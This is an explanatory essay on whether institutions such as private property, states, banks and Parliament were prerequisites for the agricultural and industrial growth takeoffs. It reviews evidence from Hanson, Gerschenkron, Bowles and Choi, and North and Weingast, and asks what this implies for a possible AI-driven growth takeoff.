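# Institutional and cultural prerequisites of past growth takeoffs and their counterparts for AI

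## What would it mean for a growth takeoff to have prerequisites?

A growth takeoff is a lasting rise in an economy's growth rate. There have been two large ones in world history. The first began roughly ten thousand years ago, when farming started to replace hunting and gathering in parts of the world. Over the following millennia, farmers came to outnumber foragers almost everywhere. The second, the Industrial Revolution, began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and spread during the nineteenth to Western Europe, North America and Japan.

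Historians and economists disagree about the causes of both. Some explanations rest on coal, crops, climate or population size, and others on institutions and culture. An institution is a rule or arrangement that shapes economic incentives, such as property law, courts, taxation or company law. Culture is the beliefs, values and habits that people learn from one another, such as trust in strangers or the conviction that careful study of nature is worthwhile. A prerequisite is a condition without which a takeoff could not have started.

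Some economists and AI researchers expect an AI takeoff, in which AI systems accelerate technical progress and output growth. In its strongest form, it would bring explosive growth, meaning that world output would grow about ten times faster than it does today. The threshold is often set at 30% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. If earlier takeoffs needed courts, banks or parliaments, an AI takeoff may also need them, or something else that serves the same functions.

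### How large the past accelerations were

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, quantified both accelerations. He fitted a few exponential curves to 54 estimates of world product (the total output of the world economy) reaching back two million years. Each curve is a "growth mode", a period with a constant growth rate and therefore a constant doubling time. His preferred version has three modes. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from his doubling times.

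| Growth mode | Begins to dominate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 12% |

The last row looks odd because of how Hanson joined the curves. He combined an old mode *x* with a new mode *y* as (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a), where *a* governs how abrupt the change is. At *a* = 1 the two modes add up. A large *a* gives a sudden switch to the faster mode, and an *a* near zero gives a long blend of the two. The best fit put *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and labour, and at 0.094 for industry, which farming complemented. On this reading, the world was still in the middle of the industrial transition when Hanson wrote, with output doubling about every 15 years, and the doubling time would reach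 6.3 years at the end of the transition. A simpler model that just adds four curves together fits almost as well. It splits industrialization into a mode with a 58-year doubling time from 1730 and one with a 15-year doubling time from 1903.

In the preferred version, each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that if this happened again, the economy would double about every two weeks. Two or three past transitions are little evidence for such a forecast. When he tested the method by fitting his preferred model only to data up to 1900, it predicted that world product would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds a biological reason for doubt, which is that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility, though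 that limit might matter less if machines could substitute for human labour.

The data are poor. Nobody measured world output before the last century or two, so Hanson relied on a series that the economist Brad DeLong had built from population estimates, assuming that consumption per head long stayed roughly constant. Prehistoric "growth" in the table is therefore population growth, and estimates of it vary enormously. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) collects rates that archaeologists derived from counts of radiocarbon dates. Foragers in Australia over the past 5,000 years, and in Wyoming and Colorado between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, grew in number by about 0.04% a year by this measure. That is more than a hundred times Hanson's figure for hunting and half his figure for farming. Most records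 of living forager groups show growth of 1–3% a year. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that the rates differ because forager numbers could rise fast and then crash, while radiocarbon counts capture only slow changes in the average, which the productivity of the environment limited. Estimates of how much farming sped up growth therefore depend heavily on which period of foraging is used for comparison.

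The claim that farming raised births is better supported. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports a comparison of 200 cemeteries by Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, who estimated that births in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10 children per woman. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, the share of young skeletons suggests that the population grew for about 720 years after farming arrived, then stayed relatively stable for nearly a thousand years. Miller, Manica and Amos (2018), in *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, analyzed DNA from more than 1,700 people and found no change in population size at the start of farming. They still accept the archaeological evidence of an increase, so the null result may reflect the genetic method more than the effects of farming.

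The records of industrialization are far better, at least in England, and the argument is over when growth began. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) use wages and population to date it. When land is fixed, more workers mean lower wages, so without progress the two should move in opposite directions along one curve. They did so in England between 1300 and 1630. Wages rose when plague cut the population and fell as it recovered, and both ended almost exactly where they had started. Because wages and population then moved off the curve, the researchers infer that productivity (what an economy gets out of given amounts of land, labour and capital) did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

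These figures are uncertain. An earlier draft by Bouscasse and Nakamura estimated productivity growth at 4% a decade before 1810 and 18% afterward. The later model allows land to matter less once steam power spreads, which explains more of the growth in output and leaves less to be explained by productivity. In Gregory Clark's rival series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

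On another view, the search for what changed in 1600 or 1760 is partly misguided, because growth has been speeding up all along. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, uses DeLong's estimates to list how long world output took to double after AD 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The last of these doublings ended in 1975, and later ones took longer. If more people produce more ideas and more ideas feed more people, growth could accelerate like this without a special institution appearing at a particular date. The economist David Roodman has modelled world output in this way. But in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he reported that his model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820, and he conceded that the accelerations may be best seen as separate episodes. Another participant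 said the trouble with explaining the industrial episode is that people have "way too many stories".

### Four claims about a condition

Many of those stories describe a condition as having "mattered". The claim that banks mattered for industrialization, for example, can mean four things, and good evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Calling banks a prerequisite for a growth takeoff can mean that no country could have begun to industrialize without them. To support this claim, a historian has to show that banks came before growth in every case and explain what would have failed without them. A single country that industrialized without banks, or began growing before it had them, would refute it. A long list of industrial countries that had banks is weak evidence, because those countries also had other things in common, such as newspapers, that may not have been necessary.

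The converse claim is that banks were sufficient, meaning that industry followed wherever banks developed. Places with good banks and no industry would be evidence against this, but a study limited to countries that succeeded leaves them out. Few scholars would defend sufficiency for any single condition, but people make the same claim less openly when they propose a package of conditions and assume that growth had to follow once the package was complete.

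Another possibility is that industry would have grown without banks, but bank credit made it grow faster. If so, regions with more credit should grow faster than otherwise similar regions, and growth should speed up when credit eases and slow down when it tightens. This claim may matter most for AI, because a condition that is not needed to start a takeoff could still make the difference between 5% and 30% annual growth.

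The remaining possibility is that banks merely accompanied growth. Factory owners and merchants may have grown rich and wanted somewhere to put their money, or something else may have produced both the factories and the banks. Banks would then tend to appear after growth had begun, and an outside event that closed them would have little effect on growth. This case is hard to distinguish from the others, and economists have long disputed how to do it statistically.

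Dates can settle only some of these questions. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament against the Crown, and many accounts of industrialization treat it as central. If productivity began to grow around 1600, the Revolution cannot have been necessary for growth to start. It may still have determined how fast productivity grew afterwards, as Bouscasse and colleagues allow. It may also have been partly a result of growth, a possibility the earlier draft raised.

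### Rostow's preconditions and Gerschenkron's substitutes

The American economic historian Walt Rostow gave the best-known list of prerequisites in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). He held that every economy passes through five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, the take-off itself, the drive to maturity, and high mass consumption. During the second stage, people come to believe that economic progress is possible, education broadens, and farming becomes productive enough to feed towns and release workers for other jobs. Entrepreneurs start taking risks for profit, and banks start gathering savings. Investment in transport rises, and an effective central state forms. Only then can the take-off begin. Over a decade or two, investment climbs from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

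Alexander Gerschenkron, a historian of European industry at Harvard, thought the list described England well and other countries badly. Marx had remarked that the industrially advanced country shows the backward one its own future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth. A country that industrializes late does so when advanced machinery already exists. He argued that the gap between what it has and what it could have creates a political tension that drives people to build new arrangements, which serve in place of the missing prerequisites. He called these arrangements substitutes.

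His main example is capital. England, Germany and Russia all needed capital and business direction, but each got them from a different source. English firms in the eighteenth century were small and could largely finance themselves. By the time Germany industrialized, plants were larger and more expensive, savings were scattered and experienced entrepreneurs were scarce, so large banks supplied both the money and much of the direction. In Russia, where capital was even scarcer and distrust of industry deeper, the state provided both through its budget. Banks would later take over from the state as Russia caught up, and in Germany factories' own funds would take over from the banks.

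Albert Fishlow (2003), reviewing *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, credits this scheme with displacing Rostow's in the classroom, but he also identifies two weaknesses. Gerschenkron paid little attention to the classes and interests that fought to control the interventionist state, and he built his theory mainly on countries that succeeded, although he did treat Austria as a failure. The second weakness makes it harder to generalize from the theory, because a survey of successes can show that substitutes worked but not how often a country needed one and failed to find it.

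### Testing the predictions

*Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development* (Barsby 1969) lists six predictions of Gerschenkron's scheme. The more backward a country is on the eve of its "great spurt" of industrial growth, the faster its manufacturing should grow, the larger its plants and firms should be, and the more it should favour producers' goods, such as machinery, over consumers' goods. In more backward countries, consumption should also rise more slowly, special institutions such as banks or the state should play a larger role, and agriculture should contribute less.

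Barsby believed his was the first quantitative test of Gerschenkron's theory. He ranked France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Russia and Italy by how backward they were when their spurts began. His measures were income per head and the share of workers in agriculture, both relative to England at the same date, and the lateness of the spurt. He then checked whether these rankings matched the countries' rankings on three of the predicted traits over the next one and two decades. Gardiner (2022), in a prize-winning school essay, *How far can Gerschenkron's theory of Economic Backwardness be applied*, reports that backward countries had faster manufacturing growth and put more stress on producers' goods, but that the prediction about farm productivity failed.

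The support is weaker than two out of three suggests. With six countries, only a nearly perfect match between rankings counts as statistically significant. The later countries also started with much less manufacturing output per head, and high percentage growth is easier from a low base. Their share of producers' goods was already larger before their spurts, which Barsby read as a sign that they had absorbed foreign technology gradually. In 1973 he extended the test beyond Europe and concluded that the hypothesis did not hold there. Gardiner also found no clear pattern in China, Brazil, Australia, South Africa and India, though his data are rough.

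Barsby also left out the prediction about institutions, the one that bears on substitutes. *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization* (Good, 1973) tested it by comparing bank assets with national product in eight countries. If Gerschenkron was right, banks should have mattered little in England, a great deal in moderately backward countries such as Germany, and little again in Russia, where the state led. The growth of bank assets relative to national product during the spurt roughly fits this pattern. The ratio rose by 6.3% a year in Germany and 4.8% in Belgium, against 2.4% in England and 1.3% in Russia, though France was an exception at 2.0%. The level of the ratio shows the reverse pattern, since twenty years into the spurt bank assets equalled 16% of national product in Germany, 30% in England and 23% in Russia.

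Good's explanation was that German banks may have been catching up with the demands of industry, in which case they accompanied growth more than they caused it. He allowed that the banks' guidance of firms may have mattered more than their size, but his ratios could not measure guidance. Sweden's bank assets already equalled 49% of national product when its spurt began in 1880, so a large banking sector had not been enough to start industrial growth earlier. Nor was one necessary at the start, since Germany's spurt began with bank assets at 5%.

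Gerschenkron's idea therefore holds up better as a way of asking the question than as a law of development. Applying it to AI is complicated by the fact that his substitutes helped countries adopt technology that others had already invented. Barsby excluded England from his test because a pioneer has nobody to borrow from. The first economy to go through an AI takeoff would also have nobody to borrow the technology from, although it would inherit courts, companies, banks and tax offices that eighteenth-century England had only in part. These institutions do jobs such as enforcing promises, pooling savings and deciding who is liable for a loss. The question for AI is which of those jobs must still be done when AI systems do most of the work, and which of the human institutions that now do them have substitutes.

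## Did farming need private property and states first?

A farmer who plants barley works for months before eating any of it. Among foragers, custom usually lets every member use the group's land and obliges anyone who brings in a lot of food to share it, so a planter does all the work and gets a fraction of the crop. About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. They gave up farming after the rest of the group harvested the rice and shared it out among everyone.

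Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, argue that this problem held farming back for most of human history. On their account, foragers knew how seeds grow, but farming could not last until a group had rules that let people keep what they produced. If they are right, private property was a prerequisite for the first growth takeoff.

### The puzzle of low returns

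Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that early farming returned fewer calories per hour of work than foraging. Had it returned far more, people might have taken it up even though they had to share the harvest. He used data on 15 cereal crops grown with hand tools and five foraging populations, counting the time spent processing grain and subtracting grain lost in storage or kept for seed. Farming returned an average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging 1,662, a ratio of 0.63. The ratio falls just below 0.6 after adjustments for the wait before a harvest and the risk of relying on one or two crops.

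Most of the likely biases favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want. The estimate is still rough. A rank-based test finds a clear difference, but a comparison of the two averages narrowly misses significance at the 5% level because there are only five foraging populations.

Farming produced far more food from a given area than foraging. A hectare of wheat in early Neolithic (late Stone Age) Europe could supply over two-thirds of a family's calories, whereas recent foragers used about 60 square kilometres per family. But land was plentiful and labour scarce when farming began, so it is unclear why people would have wanted to save land.

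Population pressure is one possible answer. According to *Spread of the cycles*, each extra hour of foraging yields less as an area's population grows, while farmers with plenty of land to clear keep roughly the same return, so a little farming becomes worthwhile above a certain population density. Bowles accepts that foragers could gain by replacing their least rewarding work with some cultivation. He doubts that this explains a complete switch, because as people farm more, the foraging they still do is increasingly the most rewarding kind.

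Bowles and Choi add that burials in the Levant point to almost eight centuries of stable or falling population before farming began there. They also cite records of 870 small-scale societies, mostly from the mid-twentieth century. Nearly half got at most 15% or at least 85% of their food from farming, and only 21% were near the middle. Gradual adoption should have left more societies in between, but such recent records are an uncertain guide to what happened 11,000 years ago.

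### How the model works

The 2019 model is a game in which members of a group meet in pairs, each with some food worth *v*. For each person's food, a player can act as a Dove, who is willing to share it, or a Hawk, who claims all of it. Two Doves split the food equally, and a Hawk takes everything from a Dove. Two Hawks fight, each with an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers harm *c*. Since *c* is larger than *v*, the average payoff from a fight, (*v* − *c*)/2, is negative.

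Players follow one of two strategies. "Civics" share with everyone except people who have refused to share in the past, whom they fight. "Bourgeois" players keep what they produce and fight to defend it. They contest someone else's food with probability μ, which is high when it is hard to tell whose food it is. Adding up both players' food gives these average payoffs:

| Strategy | Against a Civic | Against a Bourgeois |
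|---|---|---|
| Civic | *v* | (1 − μ)*v* + (1 + μ)(*v* − *c*)/2 |
| Bourgeois | (1 + μ)(*v* − *c*)/2 | *v* − μ*c* |

Someone who claims private property in a group of Civics gets into a fight at every encounter, so nobody wants to be the first to claim it. Members do better by becoming Bourgeois only once the Bourgeois share of the group exceeds [*v*(1 − μ) + *c*(1 + μ)]/2*c*. If the food is worth 1 (*v*) and the harm from losing a fight is 2 (*c*), the threshold is 75% when nobody contests possession (μ = 0) and 87.5% when people contest it half the time (μ = 0.5). The group drifts back to sharing if the Bourgeois share is below the threshold, and everyone ends up respecting property if it is above.

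Players also choose between foraging and farming. A farmer has to invest an amount *z*, such as seed, and loses it if someone else takes the crop. In a group of Civics, farming therefore pays only if its output, after subtracting *z*, exceeds that of foraging by more than *z*. The advantage of farming is that fields, grain stores and penned animals are easier to mark out and defend than wild game, so μ is lower. If everyone is Bourgeois, farming pays when

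μ_a < [2(*v*_a − *v*_f) + μ_f(*v*_f + *c*)] / (*v*_a + *z* + *c*),

where *a* stands for agriculture, *f* for foraging, and *v*_a is farm output after subtracting *z*.

For example, suppose that foraged food is worth 1, losing a fight subtracts 2, people contest wild food half the time, and seed equals a third of net farm output. A farmer who produces 10% less than a forager still does better if people contest crops less than about 41% of the time. At Bowles's ratio of 0.63, that threshold falls to about 27%. Farming can therefore spread even when it produces less food per hour, if it prevents enough fights. Nobody has measured how often early foragers fought over food or how much the fights harmed them, so the model shows only that farming could have spread this way.

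A group still has to cross the threshold at which property becomes self-sustaining. In the model, people occasionally act against their immediate interest, but less often when they would lose more by it. The group crosses the threshold if enough of them happen to claim property at the same time. Settling down makes this more likely because it is clearer who owns a house or a store of food than who owns a herd of gazelle. As μ falls, fewer people have to switch at once, and each loses less by switching. The climate became warmer and steadier about 11,700 years ago, which let more foragers settle. The proposed sequence is therefore a better climate, settlement, property and then farming.

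Chance could plausibly produce such a switch in a group with a dozen decision-makers or fewer. Bowles and Choi concede that a chance switch would probably take too long in a village of a hundred families, and suggest that the villagers may have agreed on new rules instead.

### The simulations

Bowles and Choi had earlier given farming a larger role. Their 2013 paper, *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, simulated individuals living in groups, with migration and conflict between the groups and a varying climate. Neither farming nor private property alone could explain the other's spread, but farming took off once the two occurred together. The simulated timing also matched the archaeological record. They concluded that farming and property had evolved together. In 2002 they had held that technology came first, and by 2019 they thought that institutions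 probably had. The archaeological record does not rule out any of the three views.

Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015) explored the 2013 model's parameters more widely, because exact values for conditions so long ago are hard to justify. The original study had varied one parameter and held the rest fixed. In the model, higher farm productivity helped farming to emerge but was not essential, and the switch was most likely in small groups with property rights. The outcome also depended on how much investment farming required and how likely others were to contest a crop. Migration and war between groups made little difference.

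How often people contested wild food also made little difference. This fits poorly with the 2019 argument, in which clearer possession among settled foragers starts the process, although the two models are built differently. The re-test also cannot show that real foragers behaved like the simulated ones.

### What archaeologists have found

Some foragers seem to have had private property long before anyone farmed. At Dobranichevka, a site on the Russian Plain, private storage replaced public storage at least 7,000 years before farming. At Huaca Prieta on the coast of Peru, settled fishing people probably owned their nets and stores as individuals or families, and later added beans, avocados and cotton. Nine thousand years ago, residents of Çatalhöyük, a farming settlement in Anatolia, may have shared meat but kept grain for themselves. They displayed the results of hunting in public spaces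 and stored farmed food where it was hard for outsiders to reach.

Property was not sufficient for farming. Native Californians owned boats, fishing gear and food stores, but had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived. Some early attempts at farming also failed. At Ohalo II, in what is now Israel, settled foragers cultivated wild cereals for a time about 23,000 years ago and then stopped. Archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next 8,000 years.

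Bowles and Choi fit all these cases into their model, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the model allows property with farming, property without farming, and farming that people try and abandon. It would be harder for the model to explain a village that farmed for centuries, got less from it than from foraging, and still shared its harvests with everyone. Such a village would be hard to identify, because a grain bin inside a house shows where people kept the grain, but not whether the neighbours had a claim on it.

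The claim that property was necessary also depends on evidence about how productive farming was compared with foraging. If farming's advantage had exceeded the investment it required, it could have spread without property, a possibility Bowles and Choi say they cannot rule out. They argue, however, that a large advantage should have led many more groups than the perhaps dozen that did to invent farming independently. Most of their evidence comes from southwestern Asia, and they are less confident about other regions.

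Even if they are right, early farmers may have needed only a secure claim to their crops, rather than anything like a modern land title. Le Rossignol, Lowes and Montero point out that many societies hold land communally. A family can keep the grain it grows on land that belongs to the whole village.

### When states appeared

The evidence on states is much clearer. Bowles and Choi compare the dates of the first domesticated crops in several regions with those of the first states, meaning central governments with ultimate control over justice and the use of force. The dates are in years before 1950.

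| Region | First domesticated crops | First state or proto-state | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwestern Asia | 11,500 (wheat, barley) | 5,500 (Late Uruk) | 6,000 |
| China | 8,000 (millet, rice) | 4,100 (Erlitou) | 3,900 |
| Mexico | 9,000 (squash) | 2,400 (Teotihuacan) | 6,600 |
| Northern Peru | 10,000 (arrowroot) | 2,200 (Moche) | 7,800 |
| West Africa | 5,000 (sorghum) | 1,500 (Ghana) | 3,500 |
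| Highland New Guinea | over 7,000 (yam, banana, taro) | none before colonization | – |

Researchers have studied southwestern Asia far more thoroughly than the other regions. The gaps in the Americas may overstate how long people there had depended on farming, since a group can grow squash and still get most of its food from the wild. But errors of a few centuries would not change the order anywhere in the table, so states cannot have been a prerequisite for farming.

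The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have suggested that some weaker form of elite power forced foragers to settle and farm, and they point to the monumental buildings at Göbekli Tepe in Anatolia. But the archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef dates farming in the region to at least 500 years before those buildings. The burials and houses at Abu Hureyra in Syria, one of the best-studied early farming villages, show no sign of political hierarchy.

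### Why states followed farming in some places

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue in *The Origin of the State* that the type of crop mattered more to the rise of states than how productive the land was. The traditional view is that farming made land more productive, which created a surplus that fed rulers and officials. Cereals ripen at about the same time and keep well in storage, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the grain away. Farmers can leave many root crops in the ground until they need them, and the roots often spoil soon after harvest. Bowles puts storage losses at about 10% for cereals and at least twice that for cassava and other tubers. People who grow roots could therefore produce plenty of food but little that a ruler could take.

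To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used several data sets spanning thousands of years to compare how cereals and productive land affected political hierarchy. They report that growing cereals increased hierarchy, but land productivity had no similar effect. Societies that depended on roots or tubers were about as hierarchical as societies that did not farm. The researchers say the effect of cereals is causal. A correlation alone would not be enough to support their theory, because rulers have often made farmers grow cereals that were easy to tax.

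New Guinea fits their account, since its farmers grew root crops and bananas for thousands of years without forming a state. But cereals were not enough, since the first farmers in southwestern Asia grew wheat and barley and states still took another 6,000 years to appear. *The Origins of Political Institutions* dates the first proto-states in Mesopotamia to 3300–3100 BCE and offers an explanation for the timing. Priests had organizational skills that others needed, and their temples gained control over the provision of public goods. After 3100 BCE, a much drier climate made farming less rewarding, which forced the temples to share power with palaces.

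Large and lasting differences in wealth also came late. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, find that such differences became established in western Eurasia at least four millennia after farming began. They suggest that early farming communities actively resisted inequality until new farming methods made material wealth more valuable relative to labour and proto-states concentrated power. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* reaches a similar conclusion from house sizes.

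Early farmers must therefore have protected their crops without police or courts. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* notes that people can enforce agreements through reputation in a community where everyone is closely connected. Leaders with the power to punish offenders by force became the norm only with centralized states, about 5,000 years ago.

If property did allow farming to begin, rapid growth did not quickly follow. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that early farming populations in the Fertile Crescent long grew about as slowly as some forager populations. Better crops, ploughs or states may have determined how fast farming economies grew later. States could protect property across a much larger territory than a village could, but they could also seize that property, and this danger is central to the debate over property rights in Britain before industrialization.

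## Did property rights and Parliament make British industrialization possible?

In 1640 the English Crown seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had placed in the Tower of London for safety, and a wave of bankruptcies followed. People who expect such seizures have less reason to invest. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that England largely removed this danger after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. They call a government's ability to commit itself to respecting private rights "an essential condition for growth", which would make it a prerequisite for industrialization.

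Economic historians have since challenged several steps of this argument. Some think Parliament helped the economy because it could dismantle old property rights, which is nearly the opposite explanation.

### Why kings broke their promises

Suppose a king borrows money for a year. Once he has it, he would gain by not repaying it, and the main thing that stops him is the prospect of needing another loan. In a war he might lose, money in hand is worth far more to him than future loans, since he may not live to need them. Lenders can foresee this, so they charge more or refuse to lend. The king would be better off if he could make a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be hard or harmful to him.

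The Stuarts, who came to the English throne in 1603, were usually short of money. In 1617 the Crown spent £486,000 and took in £450,000. It covered such gaps partly by selling land, which lowered its income in later years, and partly by forcing Londoners to lend. That year it borrowed about £96,000 at 10% and promised to repay it after a year. It paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan year after year. They got their money back in 1628.

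Kings also took wealth in less direct ways. They sold monopolies over trades in which other people had already invested. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to limit the number. He sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The courts offered limited protection because the king paid the judges and could dismiss them. A royal court called the Star Chamber could also reverse judgments against the Crown. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, shortly before the Civil War, but the Crown's money problems remained, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million of debt.

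### The settlement of 1688–89

In 1688 William of Orange, the Dutch head of state, invaded England at the invitation of James II's opponents. James fled, and Parliament offered the crown to William and his wife Mary on new terms. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and Parliament gained the right to audit his spending. He could no longer make law by proclamation or dismiss judges who ruled against him. Because Parliament represented wealthy people, the likely victims of a default or seizure could now veto it.

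North and Weingast give two reasons why the settlement held, even though a king with an army might have ignored it. Parliament's side had dethroned two kings in forty years, so the threat to remove a third was believable. Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue for the war William wanted to fight against France, and a regular income gave him less need to seize wealth.

North and Weingast argue that Parliament was unlikely to start seizing property itself, because any group that wanted a favour at public expense now had to win over the Crown, Parliament and the courts. The officials who had once enforced the Stuarts' demands were also gone, and many interests would have resisted an attempt to replace them.

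The evidence comes mainly from government borrowing, because data on the wider economy are sparse. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. A selection of the government's long-term loans shows interest rates falling over the following decades.

| Date of loan | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1693 | £723,394 | 14% |
| March 1694 | £1,200,000 | 8% |
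| July 1698 | £2,000,000 | 8% |
| March 1707 | £1,155,000 | 6.25% |
| July 1721 | £500,000 | 5% |
| March 1728 | £1,750,000 | 4% |
| May 1731 | £800,000 | 3% |

A government that borrows much more would normally have to pay higher rates. North and Weingast therefore infer that lenders had come to see a default as less likely. They also argue that private property had become safer, since the restraints on the Crown that protected lenders protected other owners too. This second inference is weaker, because a government can repay its bondholders on time and still treat other owners badly. North and Weingast cite the growth of private markets as support, including a rise in yearly trading of one class of securities from £300,000 in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet tested the claim systematically.

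They are also more cautious in their conclusion than in their opening. They concede that England might have industrialized under the Stuarts, because it already had strong common-law rights and a robust economy, but they think it would have taken longer. If so, the settlement sped up industrialization but was not a prerequisite for it.

### Testing the argument with interest rates and land

If the settlement reassured lenders, British interest rates should have fallen soon after 1688, both in absolute terms and relative to rates in other countries. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, find neither. Rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, partly because of wars and political instability. They moved with Dutch rates, which suggests a large influence from outside Britain. Britain also paid no less for its loans than European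 countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

The table begins in the middle of a war, when the government was paying 14% interest, which makes the later fall look steeper. As North and Weingast suggest, lenders may have needed decades of experience before they trusted the new arrangement. But the longer rates took to fall, the more other explanations are possible, including peace and cheaper credit throughout Europe.

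The growth in the amount of debt is harder to explain away. Investors held about sixteen times as much government debt after nine years, most of which were years of war. They must have thought the government would pay, though higher taxes may have persuaded them as much as the new limits on the king did.

Private borrowers may not have needed the Revolution to get cheaper credit. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, collected the interest rates that the Corporation of London, the city's government, paid on individual loans between 1638 and 1683. London rates fell by 3.5 percentage points during the century, in parallel with rates in Amsterdam, the leading financial centre. By 1680 the two cities' rates had converged, with London's briefly at 4%. After 1688 they diverged again until the 1730s. Sussman attributes part of the earlier fall to lenders'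 growing ability to sell the Corporation's debt to others.

These figures show that a large fall in the cost of capital was possible under the Stuarts. They cannot show whether the Crown's own promises became more believable, because the Corporation had long been a more trusted borrower than the king. Even the Corporation was not entirely safe, since it stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt in 1683.

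The economic historian Gregory Clark used a different measure, the return on land, which is the yearly rent divided by the price of the land. If buyers fear that the king will take an estate, they will pay less for it, so the same rent will be a higher percentage of the price. If that fear ends, land prices should rise and returns should fall. Clark followed returns in Britain from 1540 to 1800 and, according to Sussman, found that the Revolution had no significant effect.

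Clark's result is strong evidence that landowners did not feel much safer after 1688, probably because they had felt fairly safe before. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of property, because the Stuarts often took money from lenders, merchants and manufacturers, whose fears would not necessarily have affected the price of farmland.

Growth also sped up only decades after property became secure. On common estimates, English income per head grew no faster between 1700 and 1760 than between 1650 and 1700, and accelerated only after 1760. North and Weingast suggest that the cost of the wars with France may have held growth back. This is possible, but it means secure property was not enough to bring about industrialization within two generations.

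### Rights that were secure but hard to use

English courts protected the property of wealthy landowners fairly well from about the thirteenth century. Kings sometimes defaulted on foreign bankers or confiscated a rebel's estate, but an ordinary landowner who stayed out of politics had little to fear. Some critics of North and Weingast therefore think the pair identified the wrong problem. Landed property was secure, but its feudal form made it hard to sell, mortgage or put to a new use.

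*Institutional Adaptability and Economic Development* (Richardson and Bogart 2008) describes how lords, families, villages and the church could all have rights to the same piece of land, enforced by several kinds of court. Someone who wanted to dig a canal or drain a field needed the agreement of everyone with an interest in the land, and even then might not be able to enforce it. More secure rights can make land harder to improve, because an heir with a secure right to inherit an estate intact can stop his father from mortgaging one field to improve the rest.

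On this view, Parliament contributed after 1688 by regularly changing property rights. It usually compensated people who lost by a change, so it protected their income from those rights more than the rights themselves. Richardson and Bogart present this flexibility as a key institutional innovation of the century before industrialization.

Parliament could do this partly because it met much more often. Charles II and James II had cut sessions short or avoided calling Parliament, and unfinished bills died when a session ended. Works in Progress' essay *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* reports that Parliament passed about 25 acts per session between 1660 and 1689, 50 to 75 in the decades after the Revolution, and 200 in the late eighteenth century. More than half of all acts between 1688 and 1830 reorganized rights to land and resources.

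Another version of the argument gives war a larger role. William's accession drew England into long wars with France, which forced the government to borrow. The borrowing helped create banks and a market in debt, which gave landowners a reason to free their land for use as collateral. This sequence fits the dates, because reforms of landed property became much more frequent only after about 1750. But there are few data on how much land served as collateral.

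### Estate acts and the dock at Rotherhithe

Many landed families put their estates under a strict settlement, a legal document that fixed who would inherit and what each holder could do. At their peak, settlements covered somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters of the land in England. The current holder could seldom sell or mortgage the land or grant a lease that would outlast him. He might owe his heirs damages for felling trees or turning a wheat field into pasture. He could change the terms only jointly with an heir who had reached 21.

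These restrictions could ruin the property they were meant to preserve. In 1829 a lawyer told an investigative commission about a client who had inherited an estate in 1762, at age eleven. The settlement gave him no right to harvest timber, so nobody had cut any for 67 years, and nearly all the old trees had decayed and lost their value.

An estate act lifted such restrictions for a single family. In 1695 the Duke of Bedford wanted to build a wet dock, an enclosed basin that keeps ships afloat at low tide, on land at Rotherhithe by the Thames. His son was dead, so he had no adult heir to join him in changing the settlement. Without an act, the family would probably have had to wait for the next heir to grow up.

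The duke and other members of the family petitioned Parliament instead. Under the procedure Parliament was then adopting, a committee investigated whether a proposal would benefit everyone with an interest in the estate. Each House then read the bill three times, which gave relatives a chance to submit a counter-petition, before the bill went to the king for assent. The Rotherhithe act placed the property in a trust that could raise the money for the dock.

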